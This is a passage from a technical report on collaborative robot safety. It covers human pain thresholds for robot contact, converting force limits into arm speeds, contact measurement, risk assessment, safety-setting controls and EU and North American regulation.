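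The Magdeburg impact results give another reason to doubt the Mainz values. Taken together, the two sets of data imply that people tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in a sustained clamp at 18 of the 28 points tested, which contradicts the main finding on duration. Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz values do not represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they strongly recommend their own values for future standards.

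However, their control group had only 11 people, a small basis for a worldwide limit. Two Korean studies add some support. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men at 15 points, and Behrens and Pliske regard a Korean study from that year as similar to their own results. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports on 40 men and 29 points. The average pressure at which pain began ranged from 22 to 113 N/cm² across the points, whereas the limits from Mainz range from 110 to 300 N/cm². An average is normally lower than a third quartile, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

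The dispute matters in practice because, according to DGUV, clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design in most applications, and pressure is usually the critical quantity because tools and workpieces have edges. The two studies agree on the limit for the back of the hand and few other places, and for the palm the older limit is nearly four times the newer one.

The 50-newton limit for small Class I robots goes back to the Mainz study. Spread over half a square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is above the Magdeburg limit at 19 of the 28 points tested.

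### Impacts on people who can move

In the Magdeburg tests, straps and vacuum cushions held the body part in place so that each blow landed on the same spot. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) left their subjects free to recoil, as a worker who gets bumped usually can. The researchers, mainly from Kyung Hee University in South Korea, tested 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and the thigh.

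The researchers used a pendulum that weighed about 13 kilograms and carried either a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres or a wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimetres. They started at 0.8 metres per second and raised the speed in steps of 0.1 until the subject felt pain or the speed reached 2 metres per second. Each man was tested with all four combinations of shape and body part, for a total of 148 trials. The average time from contact to peak force ranged from 28 to 41 milliseconds across the combinations.

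The wedge caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder, although both were solid aluminium and neither was sharp. Han and colleagues infer that a single force limit for each part of the body may not suit robots of different shapes. They also tried to measure pressure, but the film on the impactor could not reliably cover the contact area and was probably too slow to record the peak pressure.

At the third quartile, the Korean subjects' thresholds were higher than those from Magdeburg but still below the doubled limits in ISO/TS 15066. The freedom to recoil and the larger contact surfaces probably explain part of the difference from Magdeburg, and the absence of women may also contribute. The two studies also differ on which part of the body is more sensitive. In Korea the upper arm tolerated more force than the thigh, while the Magdeburg limits for blunt impacts are 130 newtons for the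 shoulder muscle and 220 for the thigh. The Korean subjects sat with a relaxed arm for the arm tests but stood for the thigh tests, so posture may have influenced the result. Because the Korean study covered only two body parts and no women, it is more useful as evidence that test conditions affect thresholds than as a source of new limits.

### The head and neck

The most vulnerable parts of the body are the hardest to study. The Magdeburg physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow there could make a subject lose consciousness and fall. They allowed tests on the head only after experiments on the arms and legs had shown that pain begins well below the force that causes severe injury. Han and colleagues likewise avoided the area around the upper spine. They also avoided the hand and pelvis, where a blow could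 break a protruding bone.

Behrens and Pliske had to estimate the neck limits. They multiplied their jaw limits by 1.1 because, in the Mainz data, the neck muscle tolerated about 1.1 times as much force as the jaw muscle. This gave a clamping limit of about 60 newtons. The older table allows 150 newtons, more than it allows for the chest. The true value is uncertain, but an integrator has good reason not to rely on the higher limit.

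Pain thresholds for the forehead can't be applied to the eyes. DGUV requires that the robot never contact the eyes or larynx, and that the workplace layout generally exclude contact with any part of the head, even under foreseeable misuse of the robot. At the bench, the integrator could use safety planes to keep the arm low and plan its larger movements close to the table. If some contact with the head remains possible, the integrator has to minimize and measure it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adds a specific requirement to assess the risk of contact with the face and head.

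### Should the limit be pain or injury?

Pain is a convenient criterion because volunteers can report it before they are harmed. Park and colleagues assume that pain begins below the level of mild injury, so a limit based on pain would include a safety margin. The Magdeburg tests support this assumption, since the insurer did not have to settle any claims. In the Korean impact tests, two men had reddened skin after the wedge struck their thighs, but nobody had a bruise. The margin may therefore be smaller for narrow shapes.

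Han and colleagues warn that such limits may make robots too slow to use effectively, and they describe research into higher thresholds, such as the most pain a person can bear or the point at which injury begins. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the average maximum bearable force ranged from 90 to 430 newtons across the body, about four times the force at which pain began. The few experiments that have produced bruises or swelling in volunteers suggest that injury begins at about three times the force at which pain begins.

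In a simple collision, peak force grows roughly in proportion to speed. If an arm could move at 1 metre per second under the older breastbone impact limit of 280 newtons, the Magdeburg limit of 110 newtons would slow it to about 0.4 metres per second. Three times the Magdeburg limit, 330 newtons, would allow about 1.2. If the threefold ratio between the onset of injury and the onset of pain holds for the chest, the present 280-newton limit is already much closer to injury than to pain. Switching to an injury criterion would then raise the permitted speed only slightly, while applying a pain criterion consistently would cut it by more than half.

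An injury criterion would also need a different percentile. At the third quartile for pain, three-quarters of people feel something unpleasant. If a committee applied the same rule to injury, three-quarters of the people struck at the limit could be bruised. The committee would have to choose a value that protects nearly everyone, which would reduce the gain in speed. Finding that value requires data on the most easily injured people, which are difficult to obtain ethically. Researchers have used pig skin as a substitute, and Han and colleagues set their maximum speed partly from tests on minipigs.

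DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* permits either a pain limit or an injury limit, depending on the collision risk identified in the risk assessment. An injury limit seems reasonable for a rare accident, where a small bruise may be an acceptable worst case, but it is harder to defend where the arm might bump the same worker several times a day. The evidence for pain limits is also currently much stronger, so a committee would need better injury data before allowing faster robots.

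### The 2025 standard and the next revision

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the older values, although Behrens and Pliske had recommended replacing them more than five years earlier. The values appear in Annex M, an informative annex that the standard's binding text cites.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, describes the newer pain studies as an advance over "worst-case tabulated limits". "Worst-case" is misleading, because the older limits for the trunk and upper arm are less strict than the Magdeburg ones. The older pressure limits also came from an experiment, so the main advance of the newer studies is that they measured impacts and blunt contact directly.

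*Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066 began on 23 June 2025. Its first part will cover "biomechanical thresholds and data", and its title includes moving machine parts as well as robots. DGUV says the committees have received the Magdeburg results and will take them into account in the next revision.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report, proposes limits on force, pressure and energy for contact with any kind of machine, but only for the body up to the shoulders. ISO referred the draft back to its committee instead of publishing it.

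Until new values appear, an application can stay within the published limits and still cause more pain than those proposed in newer research would allow. If the bracket at the bench clamped the worker's palm at 200 N/cm², the pressure would be below the Annex M limit of 260 N/cm² but nearly three times the limit that Behrens and Pliske recommend.

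## Turning contact limits into robot speeds, and measuring the result

The contact limits are in newtons, but an integrator controls the force of a collision largely through the robot arm's speed. ISO/TS 15066 has a simple formula for converting a force limit into a speed limit, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps it, according to *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024). The forces from real robot arms can differ from the formula's predictions by more than 100 newtons, so the integrator also has to measure them.

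### From force to speed

The formula treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. On contact, the tissue compresses until the arm and the body part move at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds all the energy of their relative motion, and the force peaks.

That energy is ½μv², where v is the speed at which the arm and the body part approach each other. The reduced mass, μ, combines the mass of the body part (m_H) with that of the robot (m_R):

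1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The reduced mass μ is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. When a heavy arm bumps a light hand, μ is close to the mass of the hand.

Compressing a spring of stiffness k by a distance x takes a force F = kx and stores an energy of ½kx², which equals F²/2k. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, show how the specification equates the two energies:

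½μv² = F²/2k

Solving for v gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit F_max:

v_max = F_max ÷ √(μk)

The specification calculates the robot's mass as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full load: m_R = M/2 + m_L. The factor of one half roughly accounts for the parts near the base, which move much less than the tool.

### A hand and a chest

If the moving parts of the arm at the bench weigh 20 kilograms and the gripper and bracket together weigh 2, m_R is 12 kilograms. *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people interpret the specification, lists the specification's body masses as 0.6 kilograms for the hand and 40 for the back. The calculation below also uses 40 kilograms for the chest, since the chest and back are both part of the trunk.

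| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for a brief impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness, k | 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) | 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) |
| Mass of the body part, m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass, μ | 0.57 kg | 9.23 kg |
| **Highest permitted speed** | **1.35 m/s** | **0.58 m/s** |

The chest is softer than the hand and absorbs three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 newtons. But it is harder to push away, so the reduced mass in the collision is about 16 times higher, and the arm has to move at less than half the speed. The lower limit of 110 newtons that Behrens and Pliske propose for the breastbone would reduce the permitted speed to 0.23 metres per second.

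A heavier robot arm lowers the permitted speed much more for contact with the chest than with the hand. If m_R were 24 kilograms instead of 12, the permitted speed would fall from 0.58 to 0.46 metres per second for the chest, but only from 1.35 to 1.34 for the hand.

The result for the hand depends much more on the choice of body mass. A blow along the forearm has to push back the whole arm, not only the hand. Rustler and colleagues use 5.6 kilograms, the specification's average mass for a human arm, together with the force limits for the back of the hand. At the bench, this mass would reduce the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.52 metres per second.

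### What the formula leaves out

The figure of 1.35 metres per second assumes that the hand can recoil, which may not be possible if the technician moves the set-down point beside a steel post. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, treat a clamped body part as having infinite mass, which makes μ equal to m_R:

280 ÷ √(12 × 75,000) = 0.30 m/s

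With the 140-newton limit for sustained clamping, the result is 0.15. A change of a few centimetres in the task program can therefore reduce the permitted speed by a factor of four to nine. Even this version of the formula describes only the initial impact. The force that remains afterwards depends on how hard the motors keep pushing, which the formula does not include.

It isn't always clear which limit applies. Many arms back away as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 first defines quasi-static and transient contact by whether the body part can move, and later adds duration. A brief blow to a trapped hand is quasi-static under the first definition, with a limit of 140 newtons, but a reader who goes by duration would call it transient and allow 280. Kirschner and colleagues recommend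 separate terms for the body part's freedom to move ("constrained" or "unconstrained") and the phase of the force ("dynamic" or "quasi-static").

The formula also predicts force rather than pressure. The impact pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 380 newtons per square centimetre, so a corner of the bracket that touches 0.2 square centimetres may press with at most 76 newtons. If the stiffness stays the same, the permitted speed for a free hand falls from 1.35 to 0.37 metres per second.

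The robot's mass is another simplification, because the mass that a person feels on contact depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. An arm that can fold at its elbow gives way more easily than one that strikes along its full length. Engineers call this quantity the effective mass and calculate it as:

m_R = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of impact, the matrix M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, and J converts joint movements into movement at the contact point. Lucci and colleagues call half the robot's mass a rough approximation, which may slow the arm unnecessarily in some poses and allow too much force in others.

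### Predicted and measured forces

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms. They chose speeds at which the formula predicted a force of 280 newtons on a clamped hand, then drove each arm into a fixed measuring device at two distances from the arm's base.

| Arm | Test speed | Force nearer the base | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
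| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

All four arms exceeded the limit at the nearer position, the Techman by more than half. The Techman's result was surprising because the researchers had only its total mass, including parts that don't move, which should have made the prediction too high. The true errors are probably somewhat larger than the table shows, since the formula would allow speeds about a tenth higher for the masses the study lists.

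For the Franka arm, a more accurate calculation gave an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms, compared with 5.54 from the half-the-mass rule. But the lower mass allowed a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the measured forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. The half-the-mass rule had apparently overestimated the mass enough to offset some of what the formula leaves out. When the researchers applied the formula to a person's back, it mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons.

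For a single arm, the force also depends on where in the workspace the contact happens. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, recorded 934 downward impacts by a UR10e and a smaller KUKA arm, and found that the force could more than double between positions. It was lower farther from the base or higher up. For the UR10e at 0.3 metres per second and 14 centimetres above the base, the equation they fitted to their data gives about 450 newtons at 61 centimetres from the base and 270 at 89 centimetres. The standard formula gives 318 newtons at both distances.

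After the impact, the KUKA kept pressing on the device and oscillated, whereas the UR10e bounced back and never clamped it. Svarny and colleagues argue that the UR10e could therefore use the 280-newton limit even in a clamping position. At a point 80 centimetres out and 40 centimetres up, that would allow 0.36 metres per second, nearly three times the 0.13 that the formula gives for 140 newtons. Their argument depends on classifying contact by its duration, an interpretation that Kirschner and colleagues show to be uncertain. It also depends on the arm bouncing back, but the back-off on Universal Robots' current arms isn't part of the safety function.

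Rustler and colleagues measured much lower forces. Their UR10e hit a fixed device at 0.4 metres per second in 60 trials, with an average force of 98 newtons. They had put foam on the device to keep the arm's safety controller from interrupting the trials, and they estimate that the average would have been about 117 newtons without it. Their two versions of the standard equation predicted 175 and 210 newtons, and they conclude that the equation greatly overestimates the force.

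That conclusion is too general. Kirschner and colleagues measured 230 and 316 newtons on the same model of arm at a lower speed. Rustler and colleagues covered their arm with a soft, pressure-sensitive skin that detected the first touch, and the two studies also used different positions. An equation with only speed, mass and stiffness can't account for these differences.

### Padding and the type of stop

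In a 2022 study, Svarny and colleagues tested the same kind of skin in 2,250 collisions. They compared bare robot arms with arms whose skin served only as padding and arms whose skin also triggered a stop. To imitate a hand that can recoil, they mounted the measuring device on a 5.3-kilogram sliding carriage. Two of the researchers worked for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the skin.

In free impacts, the padding alone reduced the peak force by 40% to 46% on all three arms tested, and triggering a stop made almost no further difference. When the UR10e struck a fixed device, the padding reduced the force by only 6% on average. One reason may be that soft padding makes the arm's own controller detect the collision later.

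The type of stop made a larger difference in these clamping tests. Compared with the bare arm, the peak was 10% lower when the skin triggered the UR10e's protective stop and 56% lower when it triggered the emergency stop. The arm reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it braked. After the emergency stop, the arm kept pressing on the device, but with less than 140 newtons.

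The third arm was an ordinary industrial robot weighing about 255 kilograms. In free impacts at up to 0.6 metres per second, the force stayed below 280 newtons even without the skin. But when the arm struck the fixed device at one of two positions, the force exceeded 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, even though the skin triggered a stop. A heavy arm may therefore be dangerous to a limb that can't move away, even if the same impact would be tolerable for a free limb.

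Svarny and colleagues extend the formula by adding the energy that the padding absorbs. If the padding has stiffness k_s and can compress by a distance d_s, then:

v_max = √(F_max² ÷ (μk) + d_s² k_s ÷ μ)

For a clamped hand and a UR10e with 16 millimetres of compressible padding, the permitted speed rises from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second at 280 newtons. The revised formula predicted the forces on padded arms better than the original, but it doesn't work for gentle impacts because it assumes that the padding compresses completely.

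### Measuring a contact

The measuring device imitates a body part. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes its usual construction: a force sensor in a rigid housing, an interchangeable spring, and a plate with a soft damping layer. A pressure-sensitive foil on top records how the force spreads over the surface. DGUV's 2017 guidance describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

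1. The integrator selects contact points from the risk assessment. Typical situations include someone reaching in by reflex, leaning over the work or catching a falling part.
2. The integrator fits the spring and damping layer for the body part. The spring has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand, 25 for the chest and 10 for the abdomen.
3. The integrator fixes the device where the contact could occur. The arm should hit it in the middle and along the axis of the spring, because Rustler and colleagues found that the readings are sensitive to both.
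4. The arm runs into the device at the highest speed and force that its safety functions permit, while the device records at least 1,000 readings per second.
5. A low-pass filter removes vibrations well above 100 hertz, since even very fast contacts normally contain no higher frequencies.
6. The integrator compares the peak force and pressure with the impact limits and, for clamping, the remaining values with the clamping limits.

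At the post beside the bench, a contact that peaks at 250 newtons would pass the force test for a hand if the force then settled at 120 newtons, but would fail if it settled at 160.

DGUV wants the measuring device fixed even when the test represents a bump in free space, because this makes the results reproducible. But a fixed device can't recoil, so it measures more force than a free hand would experience. Kirschner and colleagues did not run their arms at the free-hand speeds of about 1.25 metres per second, because they expected the force to exceed the device's 500-newton maximum. A speed calculated for a free hand will therefore probably fail when tested on a fixed device. Mounting the device on a sliding carriage is more realistic, but the carriage's mass affects the result, and the integrator has to justify the choice.

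DGUV also found that changing the spring altered the measured force only slightly. It therefore considers the 75 N/mm spring sufficient for every body part, provided the layout keeps the arm away from the head and neck. In the formula, force grows with the square root of stiffness, so the hand's spring should give 73% more force than the chest's. DGUV's finding is another reason to distrust the formula, though using the single stiff spring is cautious whether or not the formula is right.

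Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to prepare each test position and about six trials to find the highest permissible speed. They estimate that testing three contact points and two body parts takes 5.2 hours, excluding pressure measurements and changes to the arm's path. They argue that this makes shared cells uneconomical if the work changes often. DGUV is more optimistic, since a well-planned layout may leave only a few contacts to check.

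### Standards and differences between devices

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires force and pressure measurements for applications that permit contact. Hartmann and colleagues report that this requirement is binding, but the measurement method is in Annex N, which is informative. The annex covers the springs, damping materials, calibration and number of measurements. The integrator must also give the user the limits, contact areas and effective masses.

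ISO/PAS 5672:2023 describes test methods for measuring the forces and pressures in contact between people and robots. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full standard. Hartmann and colleagues say it goes part of the way towards a common format for measurement data and records. They consider such a format necessary if simulation is to play a larger role.

Two measuring devices can give different readings for the same collision. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) tested three devices with a linear motor and a pendulum. Their peak readings differed by 5% on average, which is 14 newtons at the 280-newton limit. An arm that produces 270 newtons on one device could therefore fail on another. The shape of the contact affected how some devices compressed, depending on their materials and stiffness, and one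 case produced an oscillation. A 2026 review, *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, finds that accurate, reproducible measurement remains difficult.

These differences are small compared with the formula's errors of more than 100 newtons, so an imperfect measurement is still much more informative than the calculation. But an integrator whose result is within a few per cent of the limit should treat it as a fail and reduce the speed.

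### After a failed test

DGUV recommends first reducing the safety limits for force and speed. If the arm at the bench hits the device at 250 millimetres per second and produces a peak force of 320 newtons, slowing it to about 219 millimetres per second would reduce the peak to 280 newtons, assuming force is proportional to speed. The arm's reaction may not change in proportion, so the integrator might try 200 millimetres per second and measure again.

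Lowering the speed may not be enough if a sharp edge concentrates the pressure. In that case, DGUV suggests design changes such as larger contact surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper. At the bench, a rounded cover over the corner of the bracket could reduce the pressure without slowing the arm. The integrator could also move the set-down point away from the post, so that a hand has room to recoil, or farther from the base of the arm, since Svarny and colleagues measured lower forces at greater distances from the base.

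If the necessary speed is too low for production, the integrator can change the technique. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm could move quickly while nobody is near and slow to a tolerable contact speed when someone approaches. Lucci and colleagues propose combining the two techniques in one rule for the speed towards a person:

v ≤ d ÷ T_s + F_max ÷ √(k × m_R)

d is the distance to the person, and T_s is the time the arm needs to stop. At zero distance, only the second term remains, and it is the speed limit for clamping. However, the first term leaves out the person's movement and the reach allowance, which together made up 80% of the protective distance in the earlier bench example. An integrator would have to add both before relying on the rule.

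### Can simulation replace measurement?

In 2017 DGUV hoped that robot manufacturers would provide simulation tools that make measurement unnecessary, but it noted that none were available yet. Integrators currently choose the critical contact points from experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that, in the near term, a model of the cell could show where the forces are likely to be highest, so that the integrator would measure only those points. They think validated models might eventually replace extensive physical tests.

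The main obstacle to simulating a collision is that manufacturers do not publish how their controllers detect and react to one, although a simulation can represent the arm's mass and pose. Legnani and Fassi (2025), in *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings*, call for better models of contact and easier ways to validate real robot cells.

Statistical models avoid this problem because they are fitted to measured collisions, which already include the controller's reaction. In 2020, Svarny and colleagues fitted such a model to impacts at nine positions and three speeds. Across all their measurements, it underestimated the force by at most 3.7% on the UR10e and 9.3% on the KUKA, so they suggest adding 10% to every prediction. Kirschner and colleagues propose similar maps for each type of arm and body part, which would give the integrator a good first speed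 to test.

A map of this kind applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Svarny and colleagues do not expect theirs to hold for another arm, another direction of impact or even a different pose of the same arm. On the KUKA, changing one safety setting altered the forces by about 5%. A manufacturer could produce maps for its own arms more easily than an integrator could, but would not know the shape of the customer's gripper or bracket. For now, maps and simulations can reduce the number of trials, but the integrator still has to measure the finished application.

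## Setting and checking the limits, and the record of injuries

A passing contact measurement shows that the arm is within the limits at one point on its path. Before the bench can go into production, the integrator also has to consider everything else people will do around the arm and leave a record that others can check later.

### From risk assessment to handover

The integrator starts by listing the tasks people will do around the robot. Hartmann and colleagues found 10 tasks to consider in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 and 22 in the 2025 edition, including commissioning, software integration, changes to the application and disposal. At the bench, the list would include filling the tray, taking brackets from the gripper, clearing a jam, cleaning, and editing the task program. For each task, the integrator works out who is within reach, how the arm could hurt them and how badly.

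The assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines this as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, DGUV expects integrators to consider that someone may notice a malfunction and reach in to fix it. A worker who sees a crooked bracket in the gripper will probably straighten it without stopping the arm, even if the instructions forbid this.

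Next, the integrator decides to use a scanner to slow the robot arm when someone approaches, and power and force limiting for the handover. A small bracket suits force limiting better than large, angular or heavy workpieces, which DGUV considered unsuitable in 2017 because their inertia normally makes contact exceed the limits. If the design cannot prevent clamping, DGUV wants it to affect only the worker's arms and hands, so the layout must leave no place where the robot arm could press the worker's chest against the bench.

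Suppose the assessment allows the tool to approach the worker at 250 millimetres per second, to clamp a hand with 140 newtons and to rise 1,240 millimetres above the floor, which is below the worker's shoulders. Subtracting the tolerances of 50, 25 and 40 gives settings of 200 millimetres per second, 115 newtons and 1,200 millimetres.

The integrator then has to verify that the cell meets its specification and validate that it is safe for the intended work. An ordinary production run is a poor test of the safety controller, because a program that stays below every limit never triggers it. With nobody in reach, the integrator can command the arm to move too fast, send it towards a safety plane, move a test object into the scanner's field and unplug the scanner's cable. These tests show that the functions work, but they can't confirm a failure rate below one per million hours. Evidence for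 that has to come from the manufacturer's data.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition still requires this checking, but the table that matches each requirement to a test method is now advisory, so integrators can choose another method if they can justify it.

At handover, the user receives the declaration of conformity, the operating instructions and the force and pressure limits for each expected contact. DGUV also requires a nameplate with the integrator's name and address, since the robot manufacturer's plate covers only the arm. The 2025 edition increases the number of required handbook subsections from 10 to 23 and requires the handbook to give the settings, inputs, outputs and response time of every safety function.

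According to DGUV, the integrator may keep the risk assessment. This is a weakness if the factory later wants to change the cell, because the handbook would give the speed limit of 200 millimetres per second but not necessarily the contact that required it. A factory that expects to edit its own programs has good reason to ask for the assessment in the purchase contract.

The user is responsible for some protective measures. DGUV's examples include good lighting where contact may occur, a non-slip floor, and keeping other people out of the shared area. German employers must also assess the workplace themselves, including hazards such as psychological strain and a worker being trapped with no way to get free.

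### Who may change a limit

Universal Robots states that users cannot disable the fundamental safety of its arms, but can configure, deactivate or mute certain safety functions as far as the standards permit. Anyone who can open the safety configuration can therefore weaken the protection without changing the task program.

A password usually restricts changes to the safety settings. It works best if the technician who edits programs has a different password from the person responsible for those settings. But knowing the password doesn't prove that someone understood the risk assessment, and the password offers much less protection once a whole shift shares it.

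The 2025 edition also requires checksums, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A checksum is a short value calculated from all the settings, so a change to any of them should change it. As a simplified example, multiply the three settings above by 1, 2 and 3, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

(1 × 200 + 2 × 115 + 3 × 1,200) mod 997 = 4,030 mod 997 = 42

If someone raises the speed limit to 250, the checksum becomes 92. Real checksums are longer, so two different configurations rarely produce the same value. The integrator records the checksum at sign-off, and an inspector can later compare it with the one on the controller's screen.

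Comparing the controller's checksum with the signed value only works if the signed value is kept where the person changing the settings cannot alter it, because the controller will calculate a new, valid checksum for the new settings.

Single point of control means that only one source can command the arm at a time. According to Universal Robots, outside software can command the arm only after someone has given explicit permission, and a person can always take control back with the teach pendant. The European Union similarly requires that, on machines with several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for their stop controls. Neither rule covers who may change a safety limit, so the password and checksum are still necessary.

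### Cybersecurity

If the safety speed limit at the bench is 200 millimetres per second, an intruder can't make the arm exceed it by rewriting the task program. Changing the safety setting to 1,000 would let the arm move faster, because both safety channels would then correctly enforce the new limit. The probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) does not account for such attacks.

The 2025 edition requires both the manufacturer and the integrator to assess cyber threats, and it requires protective measures where the assessment finds that a threat could create a safety risk. Universal Robots says these measures must include ways to prevent unauthorized access to hardware, software and configuration data. Hartmann and colleagues also list user authentication and encrypted communication. Wireless teach pendants must be paired with the robot they control and uniquely identify it, since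 a technician who moves the wrong arm could hurt someone out of sight. The handbook must explain measures such as firewalls, updates and recovery plans.

Security depends heavily on the quality of the threat assessment, because an integrator has no specific duty to close a route into the cell that the assessment misses. Certificates help only in part. In December 2025 Universal Robots obtained one under IEC 62443-4-1, which covers how a company develops secure software, and it plans to have one of its software platforms certified as a product by 2027. Neither certificate would cover a factory's own network or its handling of passwords.

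The European Union's Machinery Regulation will also require machines to record any intervention in their safety-relevant software or configuration, legitimate or not. Logs of these interventions and of uploaded safety software versions must cover five years. An investigator could use such a log to find out who raised a limit, but only if each user has a separate account.

### Which changes require another check

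According to DGUV, contact forces and pressures may change after handover because of a modified application, a new program, new parts, worn joints or brakes, or incidents such as crashes, accidents and repairs. The table applies this list to the bench and adds the arrival of a second worker, because DGUV considers another person's presence a particular hazard of these workplaces.

| Change | Effect on the limits | What to check |
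|---|---|---|
| The technician speeds up a movement without changing its path | They still hold | Whether the original measurements used the highest speed the limits allow |
| The arm now sets brackets down beside a steel post | They still hold | Clamping force and pressure at the post |
| The factory switches to a longer bracket | They hold only at the defined tool points | Tool points, payload and contact at the new corner |
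| The brakes wear | Stops that rely on the brakes may take longer | Stopping distance and a reference measurement of contact force |
| The arm crashes and a mechanic replaces a joint | Sensors or mechanical parts may no longer match the settings | Function tests and a reference measurement |
| A second worker joins the first | They still hold | Scanner zones and possible contact with the second person |

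In four of the six cases, the safety controller still enforces the limits the integrator set, at least at every point it monitors, but those limits may no longer be low enough. A setting of 200 millimetres per second applies to any task program, but the integrator judged it sufficient for a particular bracket, path and layout. The controller has no information about that judgement, so it can't report when the judgement no longer applies.

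For some types of robot, DGUV accepts the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements after wear or repair, instead of a complete new series of measurements. It also calls for yearly inspections that include at least a visual check and function tests.

If the factory relies on yearly inspections alone, an unsafe change made at a random time in the year and not reported will stay in place for six months on average. The factory therefore depends on the technician recognising that moving a set-down point is a safety matter. It could reduce this dependence by also recording a checksum of the task program and having someone review the risk assessment whenever the checksum changes.

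### European law at the end of 2026

The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies to new robot cells in the European Union until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. Member states must continue to allow the sale of products that companies placed on the market under the directive before that date. Universal Robots says its existing arms can keep operating under their original certification. They can receive the software it is preparing for the 2025 standard, but this will not make them compliant with it.

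The regulation sets legal requirements, and a standard gives detailed ways to meet them. A cell that follows a standard benefits from a legal presumption of conformity only if the European Union has published that standard's reference in its Official Journal. An integrator should check the status of the exact edition, because a current ISO standard may not have this effect.

Under the regulation, a factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the cell's manufacturer, and so does a company that makes a "substantial modification" to an existing machine. The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

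The threshold for a substantial modification is much higher than DGUV's threshold for repeating a check. For example, moving the set-down point beside the post creates a new hazard. If the factory can solve this by moving the post, the change is probably not a substantial modification. If it has to add a scanner and alter the safety control system, the change probably is substantial, and the factory takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. In both cases someone has to reassess the contact.

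### Self-learning safety components and the AI Act

The regulation has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", such as a camera system that detects people, decides when the arm must stop, and continues to learn. The European Parliament lists these components among six categories that need assessment by a third party. Learning systems built into a machine also need this assessment, but only for the part that performs the safety function. Machine learning that only plans how to pick up a bracket is outside this category.

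The EU regulation's 38 definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that stops learning before it is sold. Even if it doesn't, a camera that detects people is on a second list of products with special assessment procedures. One of the procedures for that list doesn't involve an outside body, so the classification could determine whether anyone independent examines the system.

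The regulation also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. For software-based safety systems in such machines, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for a year.

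The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the act where only a few provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

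EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, says a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI safety component, though the effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, manufacturers must meet the regulation's own rules on learning systems. They may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply until equivalent machinery standards are available.

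### North America

The United States and Canada publish their own versions of ISO 10218, called R15.06 and Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (February 2025) reported that both countries were working on new versions and expected to release them that year. The American version has since appeared as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

Unlike the European regulation, these standards are voluntary. OSHA has no robot-specific regulation and relies on its general machinery rules and on employers' general duty to protect workers. R15.06 helps show what the industry recognises as good practice, and a buyer can make it binding by contract.

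### Deaths and severe injuries

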